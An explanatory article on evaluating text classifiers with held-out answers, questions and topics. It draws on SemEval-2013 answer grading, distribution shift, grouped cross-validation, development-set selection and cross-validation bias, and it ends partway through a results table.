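# Testing text classifiers on held-out answers, questions and topics

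## The three kinds of held-out test set

Text classification means giving a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels: spam or not spam, for or against a proposal, correct or incorrect. Most text classifiers learn from texts that people have already labelled. A developer fits the classifier to some of these texts (the training data) and keeps the rest back as test data. The score on the test data estimates how well the classifier will do on texts that nobody has labelled yet.

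The estimate assumes that training and test examples are independent draws from one distribution (usually shortened to "i.i.d."), and that the texts the classifier is later used on will come from that distribution too. If this holds, a random split, which assigns each example to training or test by chance, is good enough. Many collections of labelled text violate the assumption because their texts come in groups. For example, exam answers are grouped by question and course, and arguments about proposals are grouped by proposal and policy area.

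Take an invented set of 32 exam answers, with four students' answers to each of eight questions in three topics.

| Topic | Question | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Why does the bulb go out when the switch opens? | train | train | train | A |
| Electricity | What does a battery do in a circuit? | train | A | train | train |
| Electricity | Why did the fuse melt? | Q | Q | Q | Q |
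| Plants | How do seeds travel? | train | train | A | train |
| Plants | Why do roots grow downwards? | A | train | train | train |
| Plants | What do leaves do with sunlight? | Q | Q | Q | Q |
| Sound | Why does a drum skin shake? | T | T | T | T |
| Sound | Why can you hear a train through the rail? | T | T | T | T |

The cells marked A are held-out answers to questions whose other answers were used to train the classifier. The cells marked Q are held-out questions. Their whole row is missing from training, but training includes other questions on the same topic. The cells marked T are held-out topics, whose whole block is missing from training. Researchers who study answer grading call these three sets "unseen answers", "unseen questions" and "unseen domains". Researchers in other fields use "cross-topic" or "cross-target" for held-out topics.

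Answers in one row are not independent of each other. Four explanations of why a fuse melted will share most of their vocabulary, and one marking standard applies to all of them, so a classifier can learn a good deal about one answer from the other three labelled answers. If a developer picks a quarter of the 32 answers at random for testing, the chance that a given test answer has no other answer from its row in the training set is below one in a hundred. With dozens of answers to each question, the chance is practically zero. A random split of nested data is therefore a test on held-out answers, whether or not the developer intended that.

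One can model such data as the result of three successive draws: a topic *t* from P(*t*), a question *q* from P(*q* | *t*), and a text *x* with its label *y* from P(*x*, *y* | *q*). A test on held-out answers repeats only the last draw. A test on held-out questions also needs a new *q*, and a test on held-out topics needs a new *t*, and therefore a new *q* and a new (*x*, *y*).

Each split matches a different use. A school that sets the same exam every year needs the score on held-out answers, which measures how well the classifier grades new students on an old exam. A teacher who writes a new exam for the same course needs the score on held-out questions, and a company selling a grader to schools whose courses it has never seen needs the score on held-out topics. The split also limits which classifiers can be tested. Saha, Foltz and colleagues (2019) point out in *Joint Multi-Domain Learning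 for Automatic Short Answer Grading* that a grader with a separate model for each question cannot generalise to new questions or new topics. A grader with a separate model for each topic, which takes the question and a reference answer as part of its input, can generalise to new questions in that topic but not to new topics.

### The SemEval-2013 student response task

The standard example comes from SemEval, a series of competitions in which research teams run their systems on the same language data. *SemEval-2013 Task 7* (Dzikovska, Nielsen and colleagues, 2013) describes a task in which each item consists of a question, a correct reference answer, and a student answer of one or two sentences. One question, from an exercise with mock rocks, is how the student separated salt from water. The reference answer is "The water was evaporated, leaving the salt", and a student wrote "The water dried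 up and left the salt." A system has to recognise that the two answers match although they share few of the important words.

Systems could attempt the task with five labels, three or two. The organisers made the coarser versions by merging labels:

| Five-way label | What it covers | Three-way | Two-way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | a complete paraphrase of the reference answer | correct | correct |
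| Partially correct, incomplete | some of the required content, nothing that conflicts with it | incorrect | incorrect |
| Contradictory | a conflict with the reference answer | contradictory | incorrect |
| Irrelevant | subject matter that does not answer the question | incorrect | incorrect |
| Non-domain | no subject matter, such as "I don't know" | incorrect | incorrect |

The five labels reflect what a tutoring program would do next. Dzikovska, Nielsen and Brew (2012) explain in *Towards Effective Tutorial Feedback for Explanation Questions* that a student whose answer has a gap needs encouragement to fill it, while a student who contradicts the reference answer needs to hear that something is wrong.

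The answers come from two corpora. BEETLE has 56 questions on basic electricity and electronics, which 73 undergraduates answered in typed conversations with a tutoring program. SciEntsBank has 197 questions from 15 science domains, which North American schoolchildren in grades 3 to 6 answered by hand. The organisers dropped questions that depended on a missing chart, and questions with several unrelated right answers. They also removed exact duplicates from BEETLE. Students had noticed the tutor's template for certain answers and copied it, so identical strings from different students would probably have appeared in both training and test data and inflated the scores. The organisers kept near-copies with spelling errors, because a working system would have to deal with them.

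The organisers set aside three of SciEntsBank's fifteen science modules in full as the held-out topics. For the held-out questions, they picked questions at random and withheld every answer to them. For the held-out answers, they picked some answers at random from each remaining question. BEETLE covers a single subject, so it has no held-out topics.

| Corpus | Training | Held-out answers | Held-out questions | Held-out topics |
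|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEETLE | 3,941 | 439 | 819 | none |
| SciEntsBank | 4,969 | 540 | 733 | 4,562 |

The SciEntsBank test sets are very uneven in size. Three modules supply 42% of all the answers in the corpus and 78% of the test answers, so a single score on the pooled test data would mostly measure performance on held-out topics. The organisers reported each set separately. The held-out-topic set has 4,562 answers, but they cover only three topics.

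"New students on an old exam" is also a slightly generous description of the held-out answers, because the organisers drew answers at random within each question and did not keep each student's answers together. With only 73 students in BEETLE, nearly every student in that test set must also have answers in training. Dzikovska and her co-authors likewise ignored student identity when they divided the data for their 2012 baseline experiments, and judged the overlap too small to matter much. They may well be right, but a classifier would face a somewhat harder test if it had to grade students who had no answers in training.

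The design predates the competition. Dzikovska and colleagues credit it to work that Rodney Nielsen and co-workers published in 2008 on the collection from which SciEntsBank derives. *Classification Errors in a Domain-Independent Assessment System*, a paper by Nielsen, Ward and Martin from the same year, describes the procedure. They first held out 3 of 16 science modules, then 22 of the 233 questions in the other 13 modules, then about 6% of the remaining answers. They called these sets Unseen Modules, Unseen Questions and Unseen Answers. Their classifier labelled each "facet" of the reference answer (for instance, that the string is tighter) according to whether the student had understood it. Each student answer therefore produced several examples, which they kept on the same side of the split. Splitting by facet would have put pieces of the same sentence in both the training and test data.

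Researchers still use these test sets, though few newer benchmarks include held-out topics. In *Rubric Spans are Label Representations*, Sun, Gombert and colleagues (2026) list six public benchmarks for answer scoring. All six have held-out answers, three have held-out questions, and only SciEntsBank has held-out topics. They report scores on new questions and topics where available, because they consider these a better test of generalisation. Their three-way labels are correct, partially correct and incorrect. They count contradictory answers as incorrect, so their three-way scores are not directly comparable with those from 2013.

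*ALICE* (Sun, Gombert and colleagues, 2026), a new German benchmark, uses the form of held-out testing that is now usual. It contains 16,572 student answers to 112 questions in biology, chemistry, mathematics and physics. Sun, Gombert and colleagues chose 22 questions at random and held out all 3,096 answers to them, then divided the answers to the other 90 questions into 10,781 for training and 2,695 for testing. They chose the 22 questions without balancing subjects, so only three are from biology and only two are available to test how a grader copes with a new physics exam.

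### Kinds of distribution shift

Data that differ in distribution from the training data are "out-of-distribution", a phrase that means little until one adds in what respect they differ. The usual vocabulary has three terms, which *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) defines by the part of the joint distribution P(*x*, *y*) that moves:

- Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, P(*x*), while the label that goes with a given input, P(*y* | *x*), stays the same.
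- Label shift is a change in how common the labels are, P(*y*), while the texts within each label, P(*x* | *y*), look as before.
- Concept shift (or concept drift) is a change in P(*y* | *x*), so that the same input now calls for a different label, while P(*x*) stays the same.

*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives examples of two of these. A disease can become more common without its symptoms changing, which is label shift. The same news story can count as local for one newspaper and as world news for another, which is concept shift.

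In SciEntsBank the label shift is slight. Correct answers make up 40% of the training data, 43% of the held-out answers, 41% of the held-out questions and 42% of the held-out topics. Label shift therefore wouldn't explain a large difference in scores between those sets. Covariate shift is present almost by definition, since a new topic brings new words.

Concept shift is the hardest to identify because it depends on what the classifier receives as input. If the input is only the student's answer, a new question can change the correct label for the same input. "It gets brighter" may be right for one question about a bulb and wrong for the next. If the input also includes the question and the reference answer, most of this shift disappears, because the two inputs are no longer the same. It can return if the developer reduces the texts to a few numbers. The 2012 baseline of Dzikovska, Nielsen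 and Brew used eight measures of word overlap between the student's answer, the question and the reference answer. The amount of overlap expected in a correct answer varies by subject, and they suspected that this kept their classifier from finding one rule that worked for every subject. Saha and colleagues give an example from electricity, where a motor that "runs" and a motor that "works" mean the same thing. A grader that learned to treat the two words as equivalent there could make mistakes in a subject where their meanings differ.

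### Macro-F1 and AUROC

Macro-F1 is one of two scores that recur in work on these splits. It is the unweighted average of F1 over the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Each label's F1 is the harmonic mean of its precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of the classifier's uses of the label that are right, and recall is the share of the label's true cases that the classifier finds.

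Macro-F1 can differ greatly from accuracy. A classifier that labels all 540 held-out answers in SciEntsBank "correct" is right 233 times, an accuracy of 43%. For the label "correct", its precision is 0.43 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.60. F1 is zero for every other label, so macro-F1 averaged over four labels is 0.15. Dzikovska and colleagues left the fifth label, "non-domain", out of the SciEntsBank average because it has only 23 training examples and does not appear in the held-out questions. Macro-F1 scores on two test sets are comparable only if they average over the same labels.

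AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies to two-label tasks where the classifier outputs a number rather than just a label. It is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher number than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Calculating it doesn't require a cut-off between "correct" and "incorrect", and a change in the proportion of correct answers does not by itself affect it.

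When answers are grouped by question, AUROC can differ depending on whether it is computed within each question or over all the answers pooled together. Suppose a grader gives the correct answer to one question 0.9 and an incorrect answer 0.7, and on a second question gives the correct answer 0.6 and the incorrect one 0.2. The ranking within each question is perfect, so AUROC is 1. Pooling the answers gives four pairs of correct and incorrect answers, and the grader ranks one of them wrongly (0.6 against 0.7), so AUROC falls to 0.75. Pooled AUROC can also be the higher of the two. A grader that has learned which questions are easy, but cannot distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, will score above 0.5 on the pooled answers and exactly 0.5 within each question.

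## How to build a split by question or by topic

To build a test set of held-out questions or topics, a developer puts each group of examples, such as all the answers to one question, entirely in the training set or the test set.

1. Choose the unit that will be new when the classifier is in use: an answer, a question, a topic or perhaps a student. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, put this before any decision about the number of folds, because repeating a split at the wrong level only gives a steadier estimate of the wrong quantity. The choice also fixes the real sample size. In their example, 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people count as 30 for any claim about new people.
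2. Give every example a group label. If the data have no such column, it may be possible to derive one. Avram and Ţurcaş (2026), in *CHiPS*, a study of how to identify the authors of Romanian texts, took it from the file names. They stripped the part numbers from the titles and found that their 400 files came from 392 source texts. Where no label exists, similarity can stand in for it. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a dataset of phishing websites, has no record of which sites came from the same phishing kit, so its creators dropped test pages that were too similar to any training page.
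3. Look for duplicates, after removing differences in case, punctuation and spacing. Delete the extra copies or put them all in one group. Otherwise a text filed under two topics can be in both training and test even though no topic is.
4. Assign whole groups at random to training, development and test data, and record the random seed. Avram and Ţurcaş assigned 276, 58 and 58 source texts.
5. Compare the sizes and label proportions of the parts before training anything, and redraw if they are badly uneven, as ALICE's held-out questions were across subjects.
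6. Fit all preprocessing on the training data alone. This includes the vocabulary, word weights, scaling and any selection of features. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, rebuilt the vocabulary and word weights of a review classifier for every new training set.
7. Check in code that no group crosses the split, and stop the run if one does. Gupta (2026), in *Spend Classification Without Leakage*, runs such a check every time the benchmark is built.

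In Python the last step takes two lines, one for the group labels and one for the cleaned texts from step 3:

```python
assert not set(group[train]) & set(group[test])
assert not set(clean_text[train]) & set(clean_text[test])
```

### Grouped k-fold and leave-one-topic-out

A single set of held-out questions may be unrepresentative. In grouped k-fold cross-validation, the developer divides the groups (here, questions or topics) into *k* folds, trains *k* classifiers, and tests each one on the fold left out of its training data. The Python library scikit-learn implements this as *sklearn.model_selection.GroupKFold*, which puts each group in the test set exactly once and needs at least as many groups as folds.

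Groups of different sizes can make uneven folds. One can reduce the unevenness by taking the groups from largest to smallest and putting each into the fold with the fewest examples so far. For example, six topics with 900, 500, 400, 300, 200 and 100 texts make three folds of 900, 800 and 700. One can balance labels similarly, by putting each group where it disturbs the label proportions least. Baygin and colleagues warn that perfect balance may be impossible because the groups have to stay whole.

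Leave-one-topic-out is grouped k-fold with one topic in each fold. Each classifier trains on all topics but one and is tested on the remaining topic, so every topic gets its own score. The overall estimate can still be very uncertain if there are few topics or they differ greatly.

To combine the folds, one can pool all the test examples and compute one score, or compute a score for each fold and average them. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026) notes that the results differ slightly when folds are unequal, but the difference can be large. If a classifier labels 60% of 900 texts correctly in one topic and 90% of 100 texts in another, its pooled accuracy is 63% and its average over topics is 75%. The average better suits a claim about a new topic because it gives each topic equal weight. AUROC should be computed within each fold because the folds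 have different classifiers, and a score of 0.7 from one may not mean the same as 0.7 from another.

### Students who answer many questions

Each question belongs to one topic, but students usually answer many questions, and many students usually answer each question. A split by question therefore leaves the same students in both the training and test sets. To separate students as well as questions, a developer has to leave some answers out. If Ana's answer to question 1 is in the training set and Ben's answer to question 2 is in the test set, Ana's answer to question 2 has to be left out of both, because adding it to the training set would put question 2 in both sets, and adding it to the test set would put Ana in both.

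Suppose 100 students each answer the same 20 questions, and the developer holds out 20 students and 4 questions.

| | 16 training questions | 4 held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| 80 training students | 1,280 answers for training | 320 answers: known students, new questions |
| 20 held-out students | 320 answers: new students, known questions | 80 answers: new students, new questions |

*Refactor Analysis* (2026), on statistical models of such tables, includes a proof sketch that the last block estimates performance on new people and new items together. Holding out scattered single cells estimates performance on people and items already in the training data. The last block holds only 4% of the answers, but a developer can test every answer once by rotating through all 25 combinations of five sets of students and five sets of questions.

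The two middle blocks are also useful test sets. BEETLE's held-out questions are a "known students, new questions" test, since the same students supplied all the answers. Biologists who predict links between pairs, such as miRNAs and diseases, face the same problem. *Uncover miRNA-Disease Association by Exploiting Global Network Similarity* uses a scheme by Park and Marcotte that sorts test pairs into four classes: both members known from training, only the first, only the second, or neither. Park and Marcotte found that prediction methods perform differently on the four classes.

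### Matched folds

Scores on held-out answers and held-out topics can be hard to compare. In SciEntsBank, the two test sets contain answers to different questions, so a lower score on new topics could partly reflect harder questions.

Waldis, Hou and Gurevych (2024), in *Dive into the Chasm*, designed their folds to rule this out. They used 25,492 arguments on eight topics, such as gun control and nuclear energy, each labelled as for, against or neutral. For the cross-topic test, they divided the topics among three test folds and, for each fold, randomly split the remaining topics between training and development data. For the in-topic test, they randomly drew arguments to make three folds with the same numbers of training, development and test examples.

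Over the three folds, both designs test every argument exactly once and use the same amount of training data, so neither harder test items nor less training data can explain a difference in scores. However, the in-topic classifiers train on all eight topics, while each cross-topic classifier trains on at most five if the topics are spread evenly over the test folds and at least one goes to development. Limiting in-topic training to five topics, including the one under test, could separate the effect of training on fewer topics from the effect of testing on an unseen topic.

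### Choosing the development set

Developers usually train many versions of a classifier, with different settings or for different lengths of time, and keep the version that scores best on a development set. If the final test is on new topics, the development set could come from the training topics, from other held-out topics, or from the test topics themselves.

The last option invalidates the test, and *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) shows how misleading it can be. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine training methods on seven image datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs and sketches, which correspond to topics here. For each method and test domain, they tried 20 random settings and chose among them in three ways. The table gives the resulting accuracy on the test domains, in per cent, for ordinary training and for invariant risk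 minimisation (IRM), which looks for features on which one classifier works in every domain. Colored MNIST is a synthetic set of coloured digits in which the relation between image and label changes with the domain.

| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training, all seven datasets | Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training domains | 67.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
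| Each training domain held out in turn | 63.8 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Examples from the test domain | 68.9 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

On Colored MNIST, IRM beats ordinary training by almost 12 points when settings are chosen using the test domain. The advantage disappears when they are chosen using held-out examples from the training domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider choosing settings on the test domain valid benchmarking, even though they tested each setting on that domain only once. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) recommends using several test domains because it is harder to tune a model to all of them, but this only reduces the problem.

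The evidence so far does not show that held-out topics make a better development set than the training topics, even though they resemble the final test more closely. With ordinary training, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz scored 3.2 points higher when they chose models using examples from the training domains than when they held out each training domain in turn. Most of that difference comes from Colored MNIST, and the average on the other six datasets is 0.8 points. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025), which tests models on new combinations of familiar attributes, also reports that development data from the training distribution usually chose better models, although the average accuracy gap to the best possible choice was still 9.26%.

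Zaveri has newer results, including some from 8,000 reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen products. Zaveri held out each product type in turn as the final test and chose settings using the other three. Choosing settings by their average and worst scores on product types held out from those three gave 82.7% on the final test, compared with 83.1% when choosing them on ordinary development data from all three. The loss was small but appeared in nine of ten repetitions.

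In a second experiment, Zaveri used two image datasets to develop a new rule for choosing settings, then tested the rule unchanged on 14 domains from two other datasets. The rule shortlisted settings by their scores on the training domains, then favored those that scored well and consistently on held-out domains. The average gain over choosing settings with ordinary development data was 0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to +1.0. In all 14 cases, the rule's settings scored better than the ordinary choice on the held-out domains, but they scored better on the test domain in only five.

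Zaveri suggests several explanations, but the experiments cannot distinguish between them. Leaving out one of three product types makes the training data less varied than the final classifier's, so the best settings may differ. Scores on a few held-out domains are also noisy, and those domains may not differ from the training data in the same way as the test domain.

Examples from the training topics are therefore a reasonable default for choosing settings, though most of this evidence concerns images. Held-out development topics are still useful for estimating performance on new topics during development. If there are too few topics to reserve any permanently, nested cross-validation can keep the choice of settings separate from the performance estimate. An outer loop holds out a topic for testing, and an inner loop chooses the settings using the remaining topics. This takes a lot of computation.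 With eight topics and 20 candidate settings, leaving out one topic at a time in both loops requires 8 × (7 × 20 + 1) = 1,128 rounds of training, according to a formula from Baygin and colleagues.

*MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019) describes a reading comprehension competition in which systems had to find the answer to a question in a passage. Teams trained on six datasets, received only development data from another six, and were tested on a final six whose identity they did not know. The organisers also made sure that no passage appeared in both the development and test portions of a dataset.

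The winning system's F1, which here measures word overlap with the correct answer, was 68.9 on the second tier and 76.1 on the hidden tier. The hidden datasets were evidently easier, since the organisers' baseline also rose, from 57.4 to 66.1. The winner's lead over the baseline is therefore more informative than its F1 alone. The lead was 11.5 points on the second tier, where teams had development data, and 10.0 on the hidden tier, where they had none, so little of it can have come from tuning to the second-tier datasets.

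### A worked example: classifying purchases

Gupta applied several splits to the same 1.26 million lines from purchasing records released by the states of California and Washington. The task is to give each line, such as "MISC PLUMBING SUPPLIES BLDG 4", a code from a standard list of products and services. Organisations buy the same things repeatedly, and under a random split about 61% of test lines had a description that also appeared in the training data.

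The grouped split treats all lines with the same description as one group. A third split tests on later periods than it trains on, and a fourth holds out whole suppliers. The last two splits keep repeated descriptions, because repeats are normal in purchasing. The table shows the accuracy of DistilBERT, a small pre-trained language model, on California's most detailed codes.

| Split | All test lines | Description seen in training | Description new |
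|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.8% | 54.0% | 29.6% |
| Grouped by description | 40.4% | none | 40.4% |
| By time | 40.4% | 53.1% | 27.1% |
| By supplier | 32.6% | 45.5% | 22.4% |

The scores are low partly because identical descriptions often have different codes. No classifier that reads only the description could exceed 79.4% on these data.

Gupta also compared the random and grouped splits for three simpler word-based classifiers, at four levels of detail in both states. The random split gave the higher score in all 24 comparisons, by 0.8 to 8.6 points. The largest drop was for a classifier that copies the code of the most similar training line, which on a random split is often an exact duplicate. DistilBERT lost 3.4 points on the California codes in the table. The drop varies too much to correct a published score by subtracting a fixed amount. A random split can also make the worse model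 score higher. On Washington's most detailed codes, the copying classifier scored 87.5% and DistilBERT 87.1% with the random split, but 79.5% and 83.0% with the grouped split.

DistilBERT gets 40.4% on the grouped split and only 29.6% on the new descriptions in the random split. It has seen none of the descriptions in either case, but the two test sets contain different kinds of purchases. The new descriptions in the random split are mostly one-off purchases, because a description is new only if every other copy of it stayed out of training. Gupta limited training to 200,000 lines, about 58% of California's total, so any one copy had roughly a 42% chance of staying out. For a description with nine other copies, the chance that all nine stayed out is about 1 in 2,600.

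The grouped split keeps all copies of a description together, so a common purchase can land in the test set with every copy counting towards the score. Common purchases are probably easier to code even if the exact wording is new, because the training data still contain near-copies and the same brand names. Gupta also cites near-copies, and adds that grouping makes the training data more varied. The second reason is doubtful, because a random sample of lines will on average contain at least as many distinct descriptions as the same number of lines taken in whole groups.

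Which figure is more useful depends on how the classifier will be used. Gupta's company sells a system that first looks for an exact match among items the customer has already coded and uses the classifier only for the rest. The comparable benchmark figure is accuracy on new descriptions in the random split, which was 31.9% for the best word-based classifier and 34.8% for one that compares sentence embeddings (numerical representations of meaning). In one month, human reviewers at three customers accepted 351 of the classifier's 1,084 suggestions, or 32.4%. The similarity to the benchmark is encouraging, but Gupta was evaluating his own product, and acceptance rates at the three customers differed by about nine points.

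## What a classifier picks up from questions and topics it has seen

A classifier can do well on held-out answers without learning to grade. From the training answers to "Why did the fuse melt?", it may learn that most students got the question right, or that answers containing "current" were usually correct. It may also memorize a few common answers nearly word for word. None of this helps with a question about seeds. It may learn that answers about circuits are usually wrong if they say that electricity gets "used up", which helps with other questions about electricity but not with questions about plants. Only the relation between a student's answer and the reference answer is useful for every question.

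One can write the classifier's score for the label "correct" as a sum:

score(*x*, *q*, *t*) = *g*(*x*, *q*) + *a*(*t*) + *u*(*t*)·φ(*x*) + *b*(*q*) + *v*(*q*)·φ(*x*)

Here *x* is the answer, *q* the question (with its reference answer) and *t* the topic, and φ(*x*) lists the words and phrases in the answer. The general term *g* applies one rule to all questions. The terms *a*(*t*) and *b*(*q*) are high for topics and questions whose answers are mostly correct. The terms *u*(*t*) and *v*(*q*) hold a separate weight for each word or phrase.

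| What the classifier has learned | Term | Useful on held-out answers | Useful on held-out questions | Useful on held-out topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How a correct answer relates to the reference answer | *g*(*x*, *q*) | yes | yes | yes |
| How often answers in this topic are correct | *a*(*t*) | yes | yes | no |
| Topic words tied to a label | *u*(*t*)·φ(*x*) | yes | yes | no |
| How often answers to this question are correct | *b*(*q*) | yes | no | no |
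| Words that signal correctness for this question, and near-copies of its training answers | *v*(*q*)·φ(*x*) | yes | no | no |

A "yes" means only that the term can help. Questions within a topic may differ so much that the topic terms help little, and even *g* may work better for some subjects than others.

A classifier's performance on a new question also depends on its design. If it keeps separate weights for each question, those weights don't apply to the new one, and only the rest of the score is used. Most classifiers don't separate their weights this way. A simple word-based classifier has one weight per word, so a weight learned from one question also applies to the next, where the same word may be evidence for the opposite label. The classifier can then perform worse than the general term would alone.

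### An example with label frequencies only

A dataset might have ten questions with equal numbers of answers. On five easy questions, 80% of answers are correct, and on five hard ones, 20% are. A rule that ignores the answer and predicts each question's most common training label will mark every answer to an easy question "correct" and every answer to a hard one "incorrect", so it is right on 80% of held-out answers. If the rule instead scores each answer by its question's share of correct answers, its pooled AUROC is also 0.80.

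A new question is as likely to be easy as hard, and the rule has no label frequency for it, so it has to guess one label for all the answers. Either label is equally likely to be right for 80% or 20% of them, so the rule's expected accuracy is 50%. The 30-point drop doesn't reflect a loss of grading ability, because the rule couldn't grade answers to the old questions either.

Checking this figure by leaving out each of the ten questions in turn gives the wrong result if the rule falls back on the majority label in the other nine. When an easy question is left out, four easy and five hard questions remain, and 46.7% of their answers are correct. The rule therefore labels every test answer "incorrect" and is right on only 20% of them. When a hard question is left out, the majority label becomes "correct", and the rule again scores 20%.

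Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, describe the same effect for single examples. Removing an example with a high label lowers the average label of the remaining data, so the training average always moves away from the held-out label. When they trained regularised logistic regression on random data, where AUROC should be 0.5, leave-one-out testing gave an average of 0.23. They correct this by also removing one training example with the opposite label, which keeps the label balance the same in every fold. In the ten-question example, removing a question of the opposite kind as well leaves four easy and four hard questions, and choosing a label at random gives the expected 50%.

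This effect is smaller for classifiers that rely less on the average label. Even so, a score well below chance in a leave-one-topic-out test with few topics is a reason to check the label balance of each training set before concluding that the classifier has learned something harmful.

### The bias of cross-validation on grouped data

Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019), in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, work out how far ordinary cross-validation, with random folds, misjudges performance on new groups. They define the bias *w* as the expected error on new data minus the expected cross-validation error, so adding *w* to the cross-validation error corrects for the bias.

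Rabinowicz and Rosset criticise the common advice to avoid ordinary cross-validation whenever data are correlated. They show that *w* is zero if the test data in cross-validation are related to the training data in the same way as new data will be in use. Random folds are therefore fine for predicting new answers to old questions, even though the answers to each question are correlated.

For new groups, they derive a formula that applies to squared error and to models whose predictions are weighted sums of the training labels, such as ridge regression:

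*w* = (2/*n*) E[ tr(*H* Cov(*y*, *y*)) − *n* *h* Cov(*y*_train, *y*_new) ]

The *n* examples have labels *y*. Each row of the matrix *H* holds the weights that turn the other examples' labels into a cross-validation prediction for one example, and *h* holds the corresponding weights for a new example. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first part of the formula measures how strongly labels covary with their cross-validation predictions, and the second part measures the same for new data. Cross-validation is too optimistic to the extent that the first part exceeds the second.

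Rabinowicz and Rosset also consider a nested model, in which each label is the sum of a prediction from the features, an effect of the large group, an effect of the small group, and noise. If topics are the large groups and questions are the small ones, this is a simple version of the score function above, with only *a*(*t*) and *b*(*q*) as group terms. For a new question in a known topic, the topic effect adds the same amount to both parts of the formula and cancels, so the bias comes only from the question effects. For a new topic, the second part is zero, so both effects contribute to the bias.

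Yuval and Rosset (2025), in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*, extend the result to any model and to several measures of classification error. If labels and predictions are 0 or 1 and the error is the share of wrong predictions, their formula becomes

*w* = 2 [ Cov(prediction, label) in cross-validation − Cov(prediction, label) on new data ]

In the ten-question example, the rule predicts 1 for half of the answers, and 80% of those have the label 1. The covariance in cross-validation is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15. On new questions the prediction is unrelated to the label, so the covariance is zero. That makes *w* 0.30, and the error rises from 20% to 50%, as before.

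With real data, one has to estimate these covariances. Yuval and Rosset fit a statistical model of the group effects, simulate new labels from it many times, and retrain the classifier on each simulated set, though they also give faster approximations. Holding out whole questions is usually simpler, but Rabinowicz and Rosset prefer their correction because holding out groups can give biased estimates when the groups differ greatly in size. Both methods work less well if new topics differ in kind from the old ones. The correction assumes that new groups come from the same population as the training groups, and Rabinowicz and Rosset leave other cases to further research.

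### Feature designs in SemEval-2013

Several entries in the SemEval-2013 student response task kept general and question-specific information separate, so we can see what each contributes. The Educational Testing Service, a US testing organisation, separated them most explicitly. *ETS* (Heilman and Madnani, 2013) describes its logistic regression classifier, which adapts a method from *Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation* (Daumé, 2009).

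Daumé's method gives each feature one copy shared by all domains and one copy for each domain. In his example, a program labels words with their parts of speech. "The" is a determiner everywhere, so the program can put a large weight on the shared copy. "Monitor" is more often a verb in the *Wall Street Journal* and more often a noun in computer hardware reviews, so the program can give it different weights in the two domain copies.

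Heilman and Madnani used three copies: one for all answers, one for the topic and one for the question. All three are active for an answer to a known question. For a new question in a known topic, the general and topic copies are active, and for a new topic only the general copy is. They copied two sorts of features in this way:

- An intercept, which always equals one. Its copies learn how common each label is for a topic or question, as *a*(*t*) and *b*(*q*) do.
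- Sequences of 1 to 11 words and of 5 to 8 characters from the student's answer. Their copies correspond to *u*(*t*) and *v*(*q*). A weight on an 11-word sequence comes close to storing a whole answer.

Features that measure the answer's similarity to the reference answer had only a general copy.

Regularisation determines how much weight goes on each copy. It penalises the sum of the squared weights, so the penalty is smaller when shared information is stored once. Suppose there are nine questions and a word must have a total weight of 1 in each, ignoring the topic copies. The penalty is smallest with 0.9 on the general copy and 0.1 on each question's copy. If the word must instead have a weight of 1 in one question and 0 in the other eight, the penalty is smallest with 0.1 on the general copy, 0.9 on that question's copy and −0.1 on each of the others. On a tenth question only the general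 copy is active, so the first word has a weight of 0.9 there and the second has 0.1.

Heilman and Madnani also submitted a version without the word and character sequences or the comparisons with other students' answers. In SciEntsBank, including these features raised the weighted F1 (an average of F1 in which common labels count more) from 0.54 to 0.64 on held-out answers but lowered it from 0.49 to 0.41 on held-out questions. Keeping separate copies of the features evidently did not prevent the general and topic copies from lowering scores on those questions. In BEETLE, the features helped on held-out questions too, perhaps because all its questions are about circuits and share more useful vocabulary.

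*CoMeT* (Ott, Ziai and colleagues, 2013), the University of Tübingen's entry, combines five classifiers, with different kinds of information in separate classifiers. Three treat an answer as an unordered bag of words, of dictionary forms, or of codes for how the words sound. They add the question's ID to the bag as if it were a word, so they can learn *b*(*q*) and *v*(*q*), but they don't use the reference answer. The fourth, CoMiC, matches words and phrases in the student's answer to those in the reference answer. Its final classifier receives only 13 summary numbers, such as the percentage of keywords matched, and not the words themselves. The fifth, CoSeC, does something similar with representations of the sentences' meaning.

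Ott and colleagues predicted that bag-of-words models would do best on known questions and matching systems on new ones. In SciEntsBank with two labels, the bag-of-words model's accuracy fell from 76% on held-out answers to 58% on held-out questions, about the same as always answering "incorrect". The accuracy of CoMiC, a matching system, went from 68% to 66%.

A further classifier that combined the outputs did worse on SciEntsBank's held-out questions than CoMiC alone. A programming error in CoSeC explains much of this, but the combination still trailed CoMiC slightly after Ott and colleagues corrected the error. They also blame the way they trained the combination. It received question and topic IDs as features and learned how much to rely on each system from ordinary cross-validation, which tests on questions already seen in training. Grouped folds would have let it learn from the systems'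 performance on new questions.

In *UKP-BIU*, Zesch, Levy and colleagues (2013) tested the value of specific words more directly. They expected such words to mislead the system on new questions. They compared a version that used all features with one that left out the "lexicalised" features, which record particular words and grammatical combinations of words. The second version kept measures such as similarity to the reference answer and the number of spelling errors. The table shows how much the lexicalised features added to weighted F1 in SciEntsBank.

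| Number of labels | Held-out answers | Held-out questions | Held-out topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | +0.069 | +0.034 | −0.006 |
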